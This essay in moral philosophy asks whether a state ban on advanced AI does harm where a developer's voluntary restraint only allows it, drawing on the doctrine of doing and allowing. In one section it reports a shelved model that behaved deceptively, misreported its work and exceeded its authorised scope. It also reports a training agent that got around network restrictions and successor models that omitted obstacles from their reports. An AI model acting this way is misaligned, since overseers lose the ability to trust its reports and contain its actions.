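# Voluntary Restraint by AI Developers and State Prohibition of AI Development

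## The argument that a ban does harm while a firm's refusal does not

A society can end up without an artificial intelligence (AI) system because the company that could build it decides not to, or because a government forbids everyone to build it. Both are now real possibilities for the most capable systems, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. People who favour holding back usually point to the danger such systems would pose, while their opponents point to the lost benefits, especially for patients who might die waiting for medicines that advanced AI could have helped to find. If some patients do die this way, it seems to matter morally who held the technology back, and how.

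Suppose a firm has trained a model that its researchers expect to speed up the search for cancer drugs. The model does badly in internal safety tests and the firm shelves it, as OpenAI reportedly did with a planned release in September 2026. This voluntary restraint binds nobody else, so a rival with the same idea may carry on. Now suppose the firm has no doubts, but a legislature makes it a crime to train any system of that class (the kind of rule for which the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is named). Researchers who still want to build the model will face punishment under this prohibition if they try.

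Even if the same patients die of the same cancers under a ban as under a firm's refusal, many people will still feel that the legislature has done something to those patients that the firm has not. The firm withheld its own help, while the legislature stopped somebody who was willing to help them.

### Doing harm and allowing harm

Moral philosophers describe this feeling using the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A person does harm by being its source, and allows harm by failing to prevent it when it comes from another source. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, I push a man's head under water and he drowns. In another, he is already in deep water and cannot swim, and I do not throw him a life preserver. He dies in both cases, and would have lived if I had acted differently. The doctrine of doing and allowing is the view that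 pushing him under is harder to justify than failing to throw the life preserver, even though the harm is the same.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a version of the doctrine based on rights, as Philippa Foot had before him. A negative right is a right against interference. For example, the man in the water has a right that I keep my hands off his head. A positive right is a right to aid or support, such as the man's right, if he has one, to the life preserver. Foot and Quinn both hold that negative rights are generally stronger, so interfering with people takes more justification than withholding goods or services from them.

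Quinn explains the moral difference between killing and letting die by what it takes for a person's body to be his own. If morality treated the two as equal, a rescue party could drive over a man trapped on a road, killing him, whenever others stood to gain more than he stood to lose. His refusal would make no difference. Quinn thinks that such a man would have no real say over his body, which would seem to belong to the community.

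Frances Howard-Snyder has replied that this does not pick out anything special about negative rights, since one could give precedence to rights over the upper half of the body with no worse a rationale. Fiona Woollard has tried to supply what is missing by arguing that a body or a belonging is truly mine only if others may neither harm it nor demand that I use it for their sake. A firm that shelves a model would rely on the second protection, though it is a further question whether a company's computers and staff deserve the protection that a person's body does.

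The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is different from the distinction between intended and unintended harm. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed her, while a man who watches a child drown so that he can inherit has only allowed the death he wanted. On many accounts, doing and allowing also differ from moving and keeping still. In Foot's example, an actor spoils a performance by not turning up. In Jonathan Bennett's, a benefactor calls her attorney to cancel a payment and so lets a starving child die. Philosophers disagree about such cases, but the cases are a reason not to conclude that a law does harm just because passing it is an action.

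### Why the doctrine is about justification

The best-known attack on the doctrine is a pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones comes in planning to do the same to his own cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him to drown. Most people struggle to see any moral difference between the two men. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that when a typical killing is worse, something else about it must explain why.

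Shelly Kagan replies that a factor may matter in some pairs of cases but not in all, so a single matched pair proves little. Quinn's reply is more fundamental, because he denies that the doctrine implies that Smith is worse than Jones. On his reading, the doctrine concerns how much justification an act needs, not how bad the act is when it has none.

Quinn's illustration, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns people who enter your home without permission. You have a right that the police stay out and a right that ordinary citizens stay out. The right against the police is easier to override, since the police can have good reasons for coming in that a neighbour would lack. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, morally worse than one by a neighbour. So violating a weaker right can be at least as blameworthy as violating a stronger one. Quinn thinks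 blame depends much more on motive and on how much harm the person expected to cause than on the strength of the right. Smith and Jones have the same motive, expect the same death and have no excuse, which is why they look equally wicked.

Suppose a board shelves a life-saving model to protect sales of an old drug, and a legislature bans such models after an honest but careless reading of the evidence. Neither has an adequate reason. Even if the ban does harm and the board only allows it, the doctrine doesn't imply that the legislators are worse people than the board members, and on Quinn's view of blame they may well be better. The doctrine would show that the legislature needed stronger reasons at the outset than the board did.

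### From murder to the surgeon's operating room

Public argument about AI has mostly treated these things as the same. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that any deceleration of AI would lead to deaths, and that allowing deaths that a prevented AI could have stopped was "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* pointed out that early investors like him stand to gain a great deal from the technology, which is a reason to check his claim but does not refute it. Fortune (2023) responded more directly by asking about the lives that AI might end.

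Andreessen's claim is also too blunt to support a contrast between firms and states. "Any deceleration" would include a company that slows down voluntarily, and calling it "murder" assigns blame. On Quinn's view, one could think a ban very hard to justify without thinking that the people who vote for it are at all like murderers.

Later writers put the complaint more carefully. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, estimates that if AI progress came a decade later, nearly a billion people would die who might have lived with faster medical advances. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned in August that a pause would stop medical breakthroughs. These arguments are mainly about how much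 would be lost, so somebody who thought that a ban merely allowed those deaths could accept every number and still oppose the ban.

The claim that a ban *does* harm came out most clearly in early 2026, in an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, prompted by a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. One commenter, who favours accelerating AI, praised the paper and wrote that a pause would probably cause "grave harm" to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. A critic objected to the word "harm", writing that people sue the factory whose carcinogen gave them cancer, but nobody sues the scientist who retired a year before she would have found the cure, or the agency that turned down her grant.

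The accelerationist replied that if someone held a gun to a surgeon's head and stopped him from saving your life, you would say the gunman had harmed you. On this view, a government that forcibly keeps AI companies from speeding up medicine harms people in the same way, and this differs fundamentally from merely choosing not to advance medicine.

The critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient but denied that force explains why, because force is neither necessary nor sufficient for harming a beneficiary. A surgeon who stops halfway through an operation and lets the patient die has harmed the patient, although nobody has forced anybody to do anything. People who force a scientist to retire harm her, but they do not harm those who would have used her discoveries.

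These cases help narrow the dispute, since both commenters condemn the gunman and disagree only about whether a ban on AI resembles his act or the forced retirement. The patient on the table is a particular person whose rescue has already begun, and a few more minutes of work would save him. Nobody can yet name the people who would benefit from the scientist's work, and she might never have made the discovery they need. A ban on training future systems looks closer to the retirement in those respects. However, a ban stops every developer at once, while a forced retirement lets all the other scientists keep working.

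The accelerationist also questioned why it mattered whether anyone could sue, since a death can be worth preventing even if no court would hold anyone liable for it. The critic then conceded that a person who dies suffers a harm, but maintained that the disease is responsible for it, not the regulator. Most people asked what killed a sick man, the critic suggested, would name his illness without mentioning whoever slowed down science that year. The critic added that people have no right to the fruits of a scientist's labour unless the public has already paid for it.

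The appeal to lawsuits is fairly weak evidence. A suit over a cure that nobody invented might fail only because no plaintiff could prove the cure would have arrived in time. The point about what killed the patient is stronger, but it may also imply that a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating does no harm, since the illness kills that patient too.

The critic's underlying complaint was about the burden of argument. People hold harmful policies to a higher standard than policies that fail to avert a harm, so calling the lost cures a "harm" puts an extra burden on supporters of regulation before anyone has shown that they deserve it. One could say instead that heavy regulation has a cost in human lives. The critic noted that Bostrom himself seemed to prefer the word "cost". This complaint makes sense only if the doctrine of doing and allowing is true, or if most people at least reason as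 though it were. The accelerationist also relied on the doctrine by treating active prevention as fundamentally different from declining to contribute.

### The argument in five steps

With the blame removed, the accelerationist's side of the exchange comes to this:

1. A firm that declines to build a system only withholds aid from the people whom the system would have saved.
2. Someone who forcibly stops a rescuer does harm to the person whom the rescuer would have saved.
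3. A ban forcibly stops rescuers, namely the developers whose systems would have saved lives.
4. Doing harm needs more justification than allowing the same harm.
5. So a ban needs more justification than a firm's refusal.

The conclusion is that a ban needs a stronger justification than a refusal, and a ban that averted a large enough catastrophe might easily have one. Premise 4 also concerns only harms of the same size, which is why the same patients die in each of the opening cases. In practice, a ban will often result in more harm than one firm's refusal, because it also stops rivals who could have taken the firm's place. So even a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results and therefore rejects premise 4, has some reason to demand a stronger justification for the ban.

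The surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation is a problem for Premise 1, even though it looks like the safest premise. Like the firm, he is only declining to go on helping, but the critic was surely right that he wrongs his patient. Whether a developer is ever in his position depends on what it has promised, who relies on it, and who paid for the work.

Premise 2 is the central issue. Philosophers have tested it on hypothetical rescue cases, and courts have faced a version of it in disputes over officials who kept rescuers away from people in danger.

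Premise 3 claims both that a ban uses force in the relevant sense and that developers are rescuers, and either claim could fail. A statute mostly works by coercion, meaning the threat of a penalty, and a threatened developer still has a choice that a man in handcuffs does not. As for developers being rescuers, another commenter on LessWrong remarked that the cancer example assumes a cure with no serious dangers for anyone else, and the accelerationist conceded that the case for acceleration depends in large part on the risk being low. A rescuer who may kill bystanders is in a different moral position from one who is unlikely to harm anyone. Some measures, such as a licence requirement or a pact among firms, fit neither premise 1 nor premise 3 neatly.

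Premise 4 states the doctrine, and drawing the conclusion from it assumes that other things are equal between a firm and a state. Quinn's break-in example gives a reason to doubt that assumption. The police may enter a house on grounds that would not excuse a neighbour, so an official role can make an act easier to justify. If a legislature has the moral standing to make rules for the people it governs, its role might also make a ban easier to justify.

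The conclusion leaves open who owes the justification and to whom. Barnett starts from a presumption of liberty, which requires anyone who wants to restrict innovation to make the case, whereas the critic on LessWrong thought that talk of harm biased the debate against regulation. Deciding whether a ban does harm or only allows it would not settle this disagreement. Someone who thinks that a ban only allows patients to die can still hold that the state owes good reasons to the developers it threatens with prison.

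## When declining to build only withholds help

A firm that refuses to build a system withholds help, but Premise 1 makes the stronger claim that it *only* withholds help. The surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also stops helping, yet he badly wrongs his patient. The philosopher Frances Kamm offers a way to distinguish such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks two features of letting someone die can make it more acceptable than killing him. The victim loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help at that time, and saving him would mean interfering with the agent. She thinks these features matter because people have a weaker claim against an agent to what they could get only through that agent's efforts than to what they have independently of those efforts.

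Suppose a firm could train a model to speed up the search for cancer drugs but decides not to. A patient who dies before the drug arrives loses years that she would have had only with the firm's help. She keeps what she has without the firm, such as her current treatment and any discoveries by other laboratories. Giving her the extra years through this firm would require getting it to use its computing power and its researchers' time on a project it doesn't want. Both of Kamm's features are present, so the refusal should be much easier to justify than poisoning the patient.

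Kamm adds that some killings share these features and are morally equivalent to letting die. On her view, then, the features determine the act's moral status, whatever we call it. This also gives us a way to test premise 1, which would fail if a firm's refusal deprived patients of something they would have had without the firm. Such a refusal would be more than a simple case of letting die, even though the firm had done nothing but refuse.

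### What a duty to rescue requires

Letting someone die can be wrong. In Peter Singer's well-known example, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and could pull her out at the cost of muddy clothes. Almost everyone thinks he must. The political philosopher David Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, argues that the child has a right to this help, and that the passer-by's duty arises from the direct physical encounter between them, not from what would do the most good overall. Miller thinks the passer-by must stop for the child even if he is hurrying to catch the weekly plane to a famine relief operation that will stall without him.

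The duty to rescue applies only when the rescuer would lose significantly less than the victim would without help. Miller doubts that anyone can be much more precise. Rescuers aren't excused because they would ruin a suit, but they presumably are if they would run a serious risk of drowning.

On Miller's account, a firm that declines to train a drug-discovery model probably breaches no duty of rescue, since it has not come across any of the patients. Singer's principle is more demanding. He holds that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, regardless of distance. Under that principle, a leading AI developer could easily have a duty to build. But the harm the system might cause also counts, so a developer that expected serious accidents would have something of comparable importance to weigh against building.

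The limit on cost may excuse a firm from training a new model, which can take enormous sums and years of skilled work. It gives a firm little excuse for withholding a finished model, since releasing one would normally make money. Jonathan Bennett argues that killing usually seems worse than letting die because killing is usually easy to avoid, whereas saving people is often difficult. He sees no moral difference between the two when they are equally easy to avoid. If he is right, a firm that withholds a finished, life-saving model can't defend itself by pointing to the cost of helping. It needs some other reason, and the obvious candidate is that the model would endanger people.

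### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave roughly this kind of reason on 28 September 2026, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model would also continue a task without asking the user's permission and use external tools when this was unsafe.

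Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. In a statement in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. But it fell short on staying within its authorised limits and on telling users what work it had done. So the persistence that would have made the model more helpful was hard to separate from the behaviour that made it unsafe. OpenAI had earlier presented GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so its successor's failure looks like a setback in an area where the company had claimed progress.

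OpenAI withheld fairly little by not releasing GPT-6.1. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* noted that the company had added two more models the week before and promised others soon. Customers therefore lost only the improvement from one version to the next. ITPro noted that OpenAI did not say whether it would continue testing GPT-6.1 internally, so it may have cancelled only the release and kept the model.

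*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work in August over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI's pause left competitors free to do as they liked. In September, the chief executives of both companies called for a slower pace, but such calls are not binding.

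OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described it as a model for complex professional projects, including financial models and scientific work. In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent in training had got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. After this, the company briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

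It is unclear how much the delay fixed. According to OpenAI's summary of its safety tests, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, which sounds close to one of the faults Jain gave as a reason for holding GPT-6.1 back. OpenAI compared them with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so the new version may still be better than the one it shelved.

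The episode fits premise 1 about as well as a real case could. Users lost only what OpenAI would have given them, and the alternative was to make OpenAI release a product that had failed the company's own safety tests. But it is a fairly easy test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better coding, computer use and professional documents, and it is hard to think of a patient who would have died from going without these for seven weeks in the autumn.

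### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of safety rules that the company imposes on itself. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

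Anthropic argues in the policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

OpenAI held a model back while its rivals went on, but that alone does not make it the more scrupulous company. It delayed one product by a few weeks. Anthropic's old pledge could have required it to stop developing more capable models until the safeguards were ready, which might have left it permanently behind.

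Anthropic's reasoning is relevant to how much help a firm withholds by declining to build. When several companies are working on similar systems, one company's refusal affects who builds the system and how carefully, and patients may wait only the few extra months that a rival needs to catch up. The reasoning has an obvious weakness, because every firm can say the same about every other firm, and then none of them pauses. An agreement among firms might solve this problem, but it would also leave beneficiaries with fewer alternatives.

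The reasoning also stops applying when a firm has no close competitors. Refusing to build would be safest then, in Anthropic's view, and beneficiaries would also lose the most from it.

### Sole developers and broken promises

Suppose that only one firm in the world could build the cancer model. If it refuses, there will be no model for the time being, but that doesn't mean the firm has harmed the patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes doing harm from guaranteeing it. If only one person can water a plant and she doesn't, she guarantees its death but still only allows it to die. Conversely, someone who slips small doses of poison into a victim's meals has killed him if he dies, even if he had a 20% chance of surviving.

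The firm might be the only one able to build the model because it got there first and hired the people others would have hired. Had it never existed, another company would have built the model. Shelly Kagan describes a case with the same structure. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, who is now king, for food. The elder brother refuses, and the younger starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and lived, but the king has clearly let him die rather than killed him. Similarly, patients might be worse off because the firm exists, even though it does not do harm to them by refusing to build the model.

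The answer changes if the firm deliberately made itself the only firm that could help, for example by buying a rival to close its cancer project. Patients then lose help they would have had from someone else. This no longer fits Kamm's description of letting die, and the firm looks more like someone who stops a rescuer.

A duty to help is also harder to escape when only one party can perform the rescue. When several people could save a victim, Miller places the responsibility on the group until a fair procedure divides it up. Each person must then do his share, and if others fail to do theirs, he has a reason, and sometimes a humanitarian duty, to do their share as well. A sole developer cannot fairly ask why the work should fall to it, as one of ten capable laboratories could. Miller also thinks that a bystander may not handcuff himself to a tree to avoid the burden of a rescue. Similarly,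 a firm with a duty to help could hardly escape it by deleting its model's weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work, unless it had some better reason for deleting them.

Whether a sole developer has such a duty depends partly on Miller's condition that rescuer and victim must normally be physically close. That condition is hard to accept when a firm has a finished drug in its warehouse and patients are dying in another city. It seems more reasonable when nobody has built the model, because nobody knows whether it would find a drug or whom the drug would help.

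A firm has less excuse for declining to build if it has promised the benefit. Some libertarian and Kantian philosophers deny that there is any general duty of justice to help strangers, but even they accept that people can take on such duties through a contract or a role, as a lifeguard does. If a firm has signed a contract to build a diagnostic system for a group of hospitals, it can't excuse itself by saying that it merely withheld a service. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown and parents who let their children starve also only allow the deaths, but nobody thinks this is much of a defence. Premise 1 may therefore be right to classify breaking a promise to help as withholding help, yet be a poor guide to how much justification the breach needs.

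Some broken promises also fail Kamm's test. If a firm promises patients a treatment and then changes its mind, those who turned down another drug trial because of the promise have lost something they would have had without the firm. Withdrawing a system that a clinic already depends on raises a similar problem.

AI companies usually describe the benefits of their products much more vaguely than this. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted a boom in scientific discovery. That may be a reason to hope for new medicines, but it isn't a promise to any particular patient.

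### Secret weights and the law of property

A firm that holds back can still restrict others if it keeps its weights and methods secret. Suppose an employee copies the shelved cancer model and gives it to a university laboratory. The police may arrest the employee, and a court may order the laboratory to stop using the model. The state would then have acted at the firm's request to stop researchers who were ready to help patients.

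The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale made the general argument in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He was criticising the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, whom he took to represent the view that people are free of coercion when the government mostly leaves markets alone. Hale considers a man who needs food and has no money. No law orders the man to work for anyone, but the law forbids him to eat someone else's food without the owner's consent, even if he could take it peacefully. The owner will lift that prohibition for a price. To get the money, the man must usually accept an employer's terms, since the law also forbids him to use the employer's machines for himself.

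Hale concluded that a government that protects property coerces everyone except the owner, as well as keeping the peace. He did not think this made property wrong, and he said that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. But if he is right, a firm's refusal and a state's ban both rely on the threat of legal force, so anyone who objects to a ban simply because the state uses force would have to object to trade secrets too.

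One can reply that withholding one's own work from others differs from forbidding them to do theirs. Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a medical researcher who discovers a new drug and sells it only on his own terms. Nozick argued that the researcher makes no one worse off by keeping the drug to himself, because others can still easily get the materials he used. Trade-secret law in the United States makes roughly the same distinction, penalising theft and leaks but allowing a rival who works out the same method independently to use it.

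Kamm's account helps explain why this matters. A laboratory barred from using the firm's weights loses only what the firm's efforts produced, but one barred from training any model of that class loses what it could have achieved by itself, as do its patients. Patents fall between the two, because a patent holder can stop even someone who made the same invention independently. A firm that patented a crucial training method and refused to use or license it would impose something like a small ban.

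The reply seems right, but it depends on others actually being able to do the work. If a few firms had bought up nearly all the advanced chips, a rival's legal freedom to train its own model would be of little use. Hale's argument would then regain much of its force, because the law protecting the firms' chips would be a large part of what kept the rival from building.

### Compelling a firm to build

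Even if a sole developer's refusal is wrong, it doesn't follow that the state may force the firm to build. Miller thinks the duty of rescue is enforceable. For example, if I can't swim and a strong swimmer is watching somebody drown, I may threaten to throw his expensive camera into the sea unless he goes in. But Miller leaves open whether the *law* should enforce such duties, and countries differ on this. Others, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, have suggested that a passer-by who ignores a drowning child acts very badly but doesn't violate any of the child's rights. If that is right, it is harder to see what would entitle anyone to force him to help.

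Much depends on what the state demands. Governments can already issue compulsory licences, which let others use a patented invention if they pay the owner. Ordering a firm to license a finished model would seriously interfere with its property but require little labour, whereas ordering it to invent a new one would require years of skilled work with no guarantee of success. The state could fine the company for refusing, but it would still need the researchers, who could resign. Forcing them to stay would be much harder to defend than threatening someone's camera.

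The person on the beach also resorts to threats because she can't swim. A state that wants the cancer model can often offer to pay for it, fund another laboratory or hire the researchers itself, and it should presumably try these things before it threatens anyone. The case for compulsion is stronger if the firm is the only one that can build the model and has nearly finished it.

The case for compelling a firm to help is weaker still if the firm refuses because it thinks the system is dangerous. An order to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October would have forced OpenAI to give the public a model that OpenAI itself said did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Before giving such an order, a government would need good reason to think that OpenAI had misjudged the risk.

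## Whether stopping a rescuer is doing harm

McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) discusses two cases in which someone stops a rescue. In the first, a man leaps off a burning building, and a firefighter sets up a net to catch him. The net stays up without anyone holding it, so she leaves to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy then takes the net away, and the jumper dies. In the second, you have given your accountant full control of your money. He misunderstands your wishes and is about to give a tenth of your income to a poor, distant village, where it would keep people alive. You phone him and cancel the gift.

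The enemy seems to have killed the jumper, while you seem only to have declined to help the villagers, but it is hard to say why. Neither of you touches the victims or creates the danger they are in. Both of you act, and in each case the victims would have lived otherwise. The enemy's malice surely affects how we see him, but it can't be the whole explanation. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey by Fiona Woollard, describes a man who takes the net from under the jumper to save his wife from another burning building nearby. His motive is the same whoever owns the net. If the net is his own, he seems only to withdraw his help, and Woollard thinks he may take it. If it belongs to the jumper, he seems to do harm, and she thinks he may not.

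This is a problem for premise 2, which holds that someone who forcibly stops a rescuer harms the person in danger. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, recalls another of McMahan's cases. A man who will be disfigured without an expensive operation seizes a rich man's wallet to pay for it, and the rich man chases him and gets the wallet back. The rich man only allows the disfigurement. Now suppose that a friend of the patient had taken the wallet to pay the surgeon. If the rich man wrestled it from her, he would forcibly stop a would-be rescuer, but he would be no more the source of the disfigurement than before. Premise 2 therefore needs an exception for people who take back their own resources, though it isn't obvious that a state that bans other people's research can use that exception.

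### Acts and harmful sequences

Quinn's rule supports premise 2. A person does harm if his most direct contribution to the harm is an action, and allows it if his most direct contribution is an inaction. Suppose you are driving two badly injured men to hospital and you pass a third man, trapped in the path of a boulder. Driving is an action, but it contributes to his death only by explaining why you didn't stop, so you allow him to die. The enemy's removal of the net contributes directly, so it counts as doing harm. A legislature that outlaws a class of AI systems also acts, so by Quinn's rule it presumably does harm to any patient those systems would have saved.

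One problem with this rule is that your call to the accountant is also an action. Quinn suggested that withdrawals of aid might need "special amendments" to his account, but, as Woollard points out in a survey, he never explained them. Under the rule, it also matters, rather oddly, whether a legislature passes a new ban or leaves an old one in force, although officials would still have to enforce the old one.

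Jonathan Bennett reaches the same verdicts by asking what else the person could have done. A person does harm if most of the other ways he could have behaved would not have led to it, and allows harm if most of them would have. Someone who pours salt on a slug does harm, because almost anything else he might have done would have left the slug alive. Almost anything else a legislature could do would leave AI developers free to work, so on this test a ban counts as doing harm. But Bennett doesn't think the number of alternatives matters morally, so someone who uses his test to establish premise 2 has to find other support for premise 4, the claim that doing harm needs more justification than allowing it.

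Frances Howard-Snyder objects to Bennett's test with a case of two assassins. One shoots a man, while the other watches and will shoot him if the first hesitates. Most of the first assassin's alternatives would also have ended in the man's death, so by Bennett's test he merely allowed it, which is absurd. A ban could raise the same problem. If a regulator stood ready to outlaw the same systems whenever the legislature failed to, the legislature's ban would count as allowing harm, even though the legislature would have acted the same way without the regulator.

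Philippa Foot distinguishes four ways an agent can be related to a sequence of events that ends in harm. The agent may initiate the sequence, sustain it when it would otherwise stop, enable it by removing an obstacle that would block it, or forbear to prevent it. Liu, in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, illustrates initiating with setting a building on fire, and sustaining with adding gasoline to a fire that is about to go out. To continue the example, shutting off the sprinklers enables the fire, and leaving the extinguisher on the wall is forbearing to prevent it. Foot counts initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing as allowing it.

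A cancer starts and spreads on its own, and a ban only keeps away something that might have stopped it. On Foot's account, the ban therefore enables the patient's death, which counts as allowing it. This is close to the LessWrong critic's claim that the disease, not the regulator, is responsible. Foot's account also has the consequence that seemed awkward for the critic's view, that a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating only allows the patient to die.

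Samuel Rickless accepts this kind of consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks malice distorts our view of the enemy who takes the net. If a passer-by moved the net to save five other people, Rickless would say the passer-by merely allowed the jumper's death. Similarly, a doctor who takes one patient off a respirator to save five others seems to let the first patient die. These cases favour Rickless, but the man who needs a net for his wife is a problem for his view, because that man isn't malicious and it still seems to matter whose net he takes.

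Another difficulty is that many guns work by removing a barrier. Jonathan Schaffer has argued that pulling the trigger essentially releases something the gun was holding back, yet nobody thinks that a gunman merely allows his victim to be shot. Rickless considers a similar case, in which someone opens the trapdoor under a man with a noose around his neck. He replies that opening the trapdoor initiates a threatening sequence of events, because none was under way until the lever moved.

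That reply may not help opponents of a ban, even though many of the people whom a future cure would save are healthy today and would fall ill only after the ban. An example from Quinn suggests that the order of events isn't decisive. A man usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. He has let the neighbour die, although the neighbour was arguably in no danger when he left. Woollard concludes in her survey that the harmful sequence must be suitably independent of what the agent does, whether or not it has already begun. A cancer that appears ten years after a ban is as independent of the legislature as one that appeared the year before. She admits that Foot's account still needs a proper explanation of this independence, because any harm that someone could have prevented depends in some way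 on that person's behaviour.

### Who provided the protection and who owns it

McMahan thinks that removing a barrier to harm sometimes does harm and sometimes only allows it. In his view, the person who removes the barrier merely allows harm if he provided it himself and it either needs more from him to keep working or is not yet in operation. Otherwise he does harm. The enemy who removes the net kills the jumper, because he didn't provide it. The donor who withdraws his own money before it reaches the village only lets the villagers die. A firefighter who moves the net to catch more people under another building also allows the jumper's death. McMahan adds that the same is true if a colleague moves it, since firefighters act as a team.

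A state that bans a privately built model did not provide that model, so if McMahan's rule applies, the state is in the enemy's position and does harm. But McMahan considered only cases in which somebody withdraws life-supporting aid or protection, and a ban on training future systems withdraws no existing aid. His rule fits a ban on an existing medical system much better. It also suggests a different verdict when a government closes its own AI laboratory or stops funding a research project, because the government, like the donor, is then ending its own contribution.

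For Woollard, whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm depends largely on who owns the barrier. In one of her examples, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, and a parked car would stop it. Bob, who needs to reach a hospital after a snake bite, drives the car away, and the boulder kills Victor. On Woollard's account, Bob does harm if the car is Victor's, but merely allows the death if the car is Bob's own.

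To explain this, she distinguishes facts that are part of a harmful sequence from background conditions. She calls the fact that a boulder is rolling down a hill "substantial", meaning that it can be a link in such a sequence. The absence of a wall in its way is normally only a background condition. An agent does harm if a fact about his behaviour is one of the links, and merely allows it if everything relevant about his behaviour is background. When Bob takes his own car, his driving matters to Victor only because it leaves a gap in the boulder's path, and the gap is background. When he takes Victor's car, Victor loses protection that was already his, and Woollard thinks this makes the gap part of the sequence.

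Woollard also changes the village case to show that ownership matters more than whether the aid is working. Suppose the donor's money sits in a bank account that pays its interest to the village every month, and the villagers have fed themselves with it for over a year. The aid sustains itself and is clearly in operation, so McMahan's rule implies that the donor does harm by taking the money out. Woollard thinks the donor only allows harm, because the money is his.

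Her account gives no clear verdict on a ban, because the banned model would belong to the developer, not to the state or the patients. Her survey suggests that a sequence is independent of an agent if his only link to it is something missing from his own behaviour or resources. The missing model isn't one of the state's resources, which suggests that the state does harm. But in the 2013 article, the barrier's absence becomes part of the sequence because the *victim* owned the barrier. Patients don't own an unbuilt model, which suggests that the state only allows harm. The firefighter's net raises a similar question, although one could say that the firefighter has given the jumper the use of it, whereas no developer has yet given patients the use of an unbuilt model.

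A law may do harm even though it is only words. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, mentions enacting a law as something that can form part of an unbroken sequence, like a registrar's pronouncing a couple married. She also thinks that allowing harm through an action is morally different from allowing it by doing nothing. So even if a ban only allows patients to die, it may not be morally equivalent to a firm's refusal.

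### A third category

Some philosophers put these cases in a separate category from both pushing a boulder and standing by. Matthew Hanser says that the enemy *prevents someone from being saved*. He thinks this is a way of doing harm that differs from killing but, other things being equal, is no harder to justify than letting someone die. He thinks it is worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. So for Hanser, premise 2 is roughly true, but premise 4 doesn't apply to this kind of harm. On his view, a ban would still be worse than merely failing to help, because the state would be keeping patients from benefiting from something that doesn't belong to the state.

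Timothy Hall calls the enemy's act a denial of resources. He argues that its moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource, whereas the status of pushing someone off a cliff doesn't. He also thinks that people have a right not to be pushed before there is any political order, but that the rules about denying resources aren't based on such rights. If a developer's right to train a model depends partly on the law, a state that bans the model also changes the rights by which Hall would judge the ban. The ban's moral status would then depend largely on whether the state was entitled to change those rights.

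Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call this category enabling and, unlike Foot, do not treat it as a kind of allowing. They ask whether an action explains how the agent is relevant to the harm, and whether an unbroken causal process connects that action to the harm. If Sue pushes a cart that rolls downhill into Bill, the answer to both questions is yes, and she does harm. If she fails to put a rock in the cart's way, the answer to both is no, and she allows harm. If she removes a rock that would have stopped the moving cart, her action explains how she is relevant to the harm, but no unbroken process runs from her through the cart to Bill, so she enables the harm.

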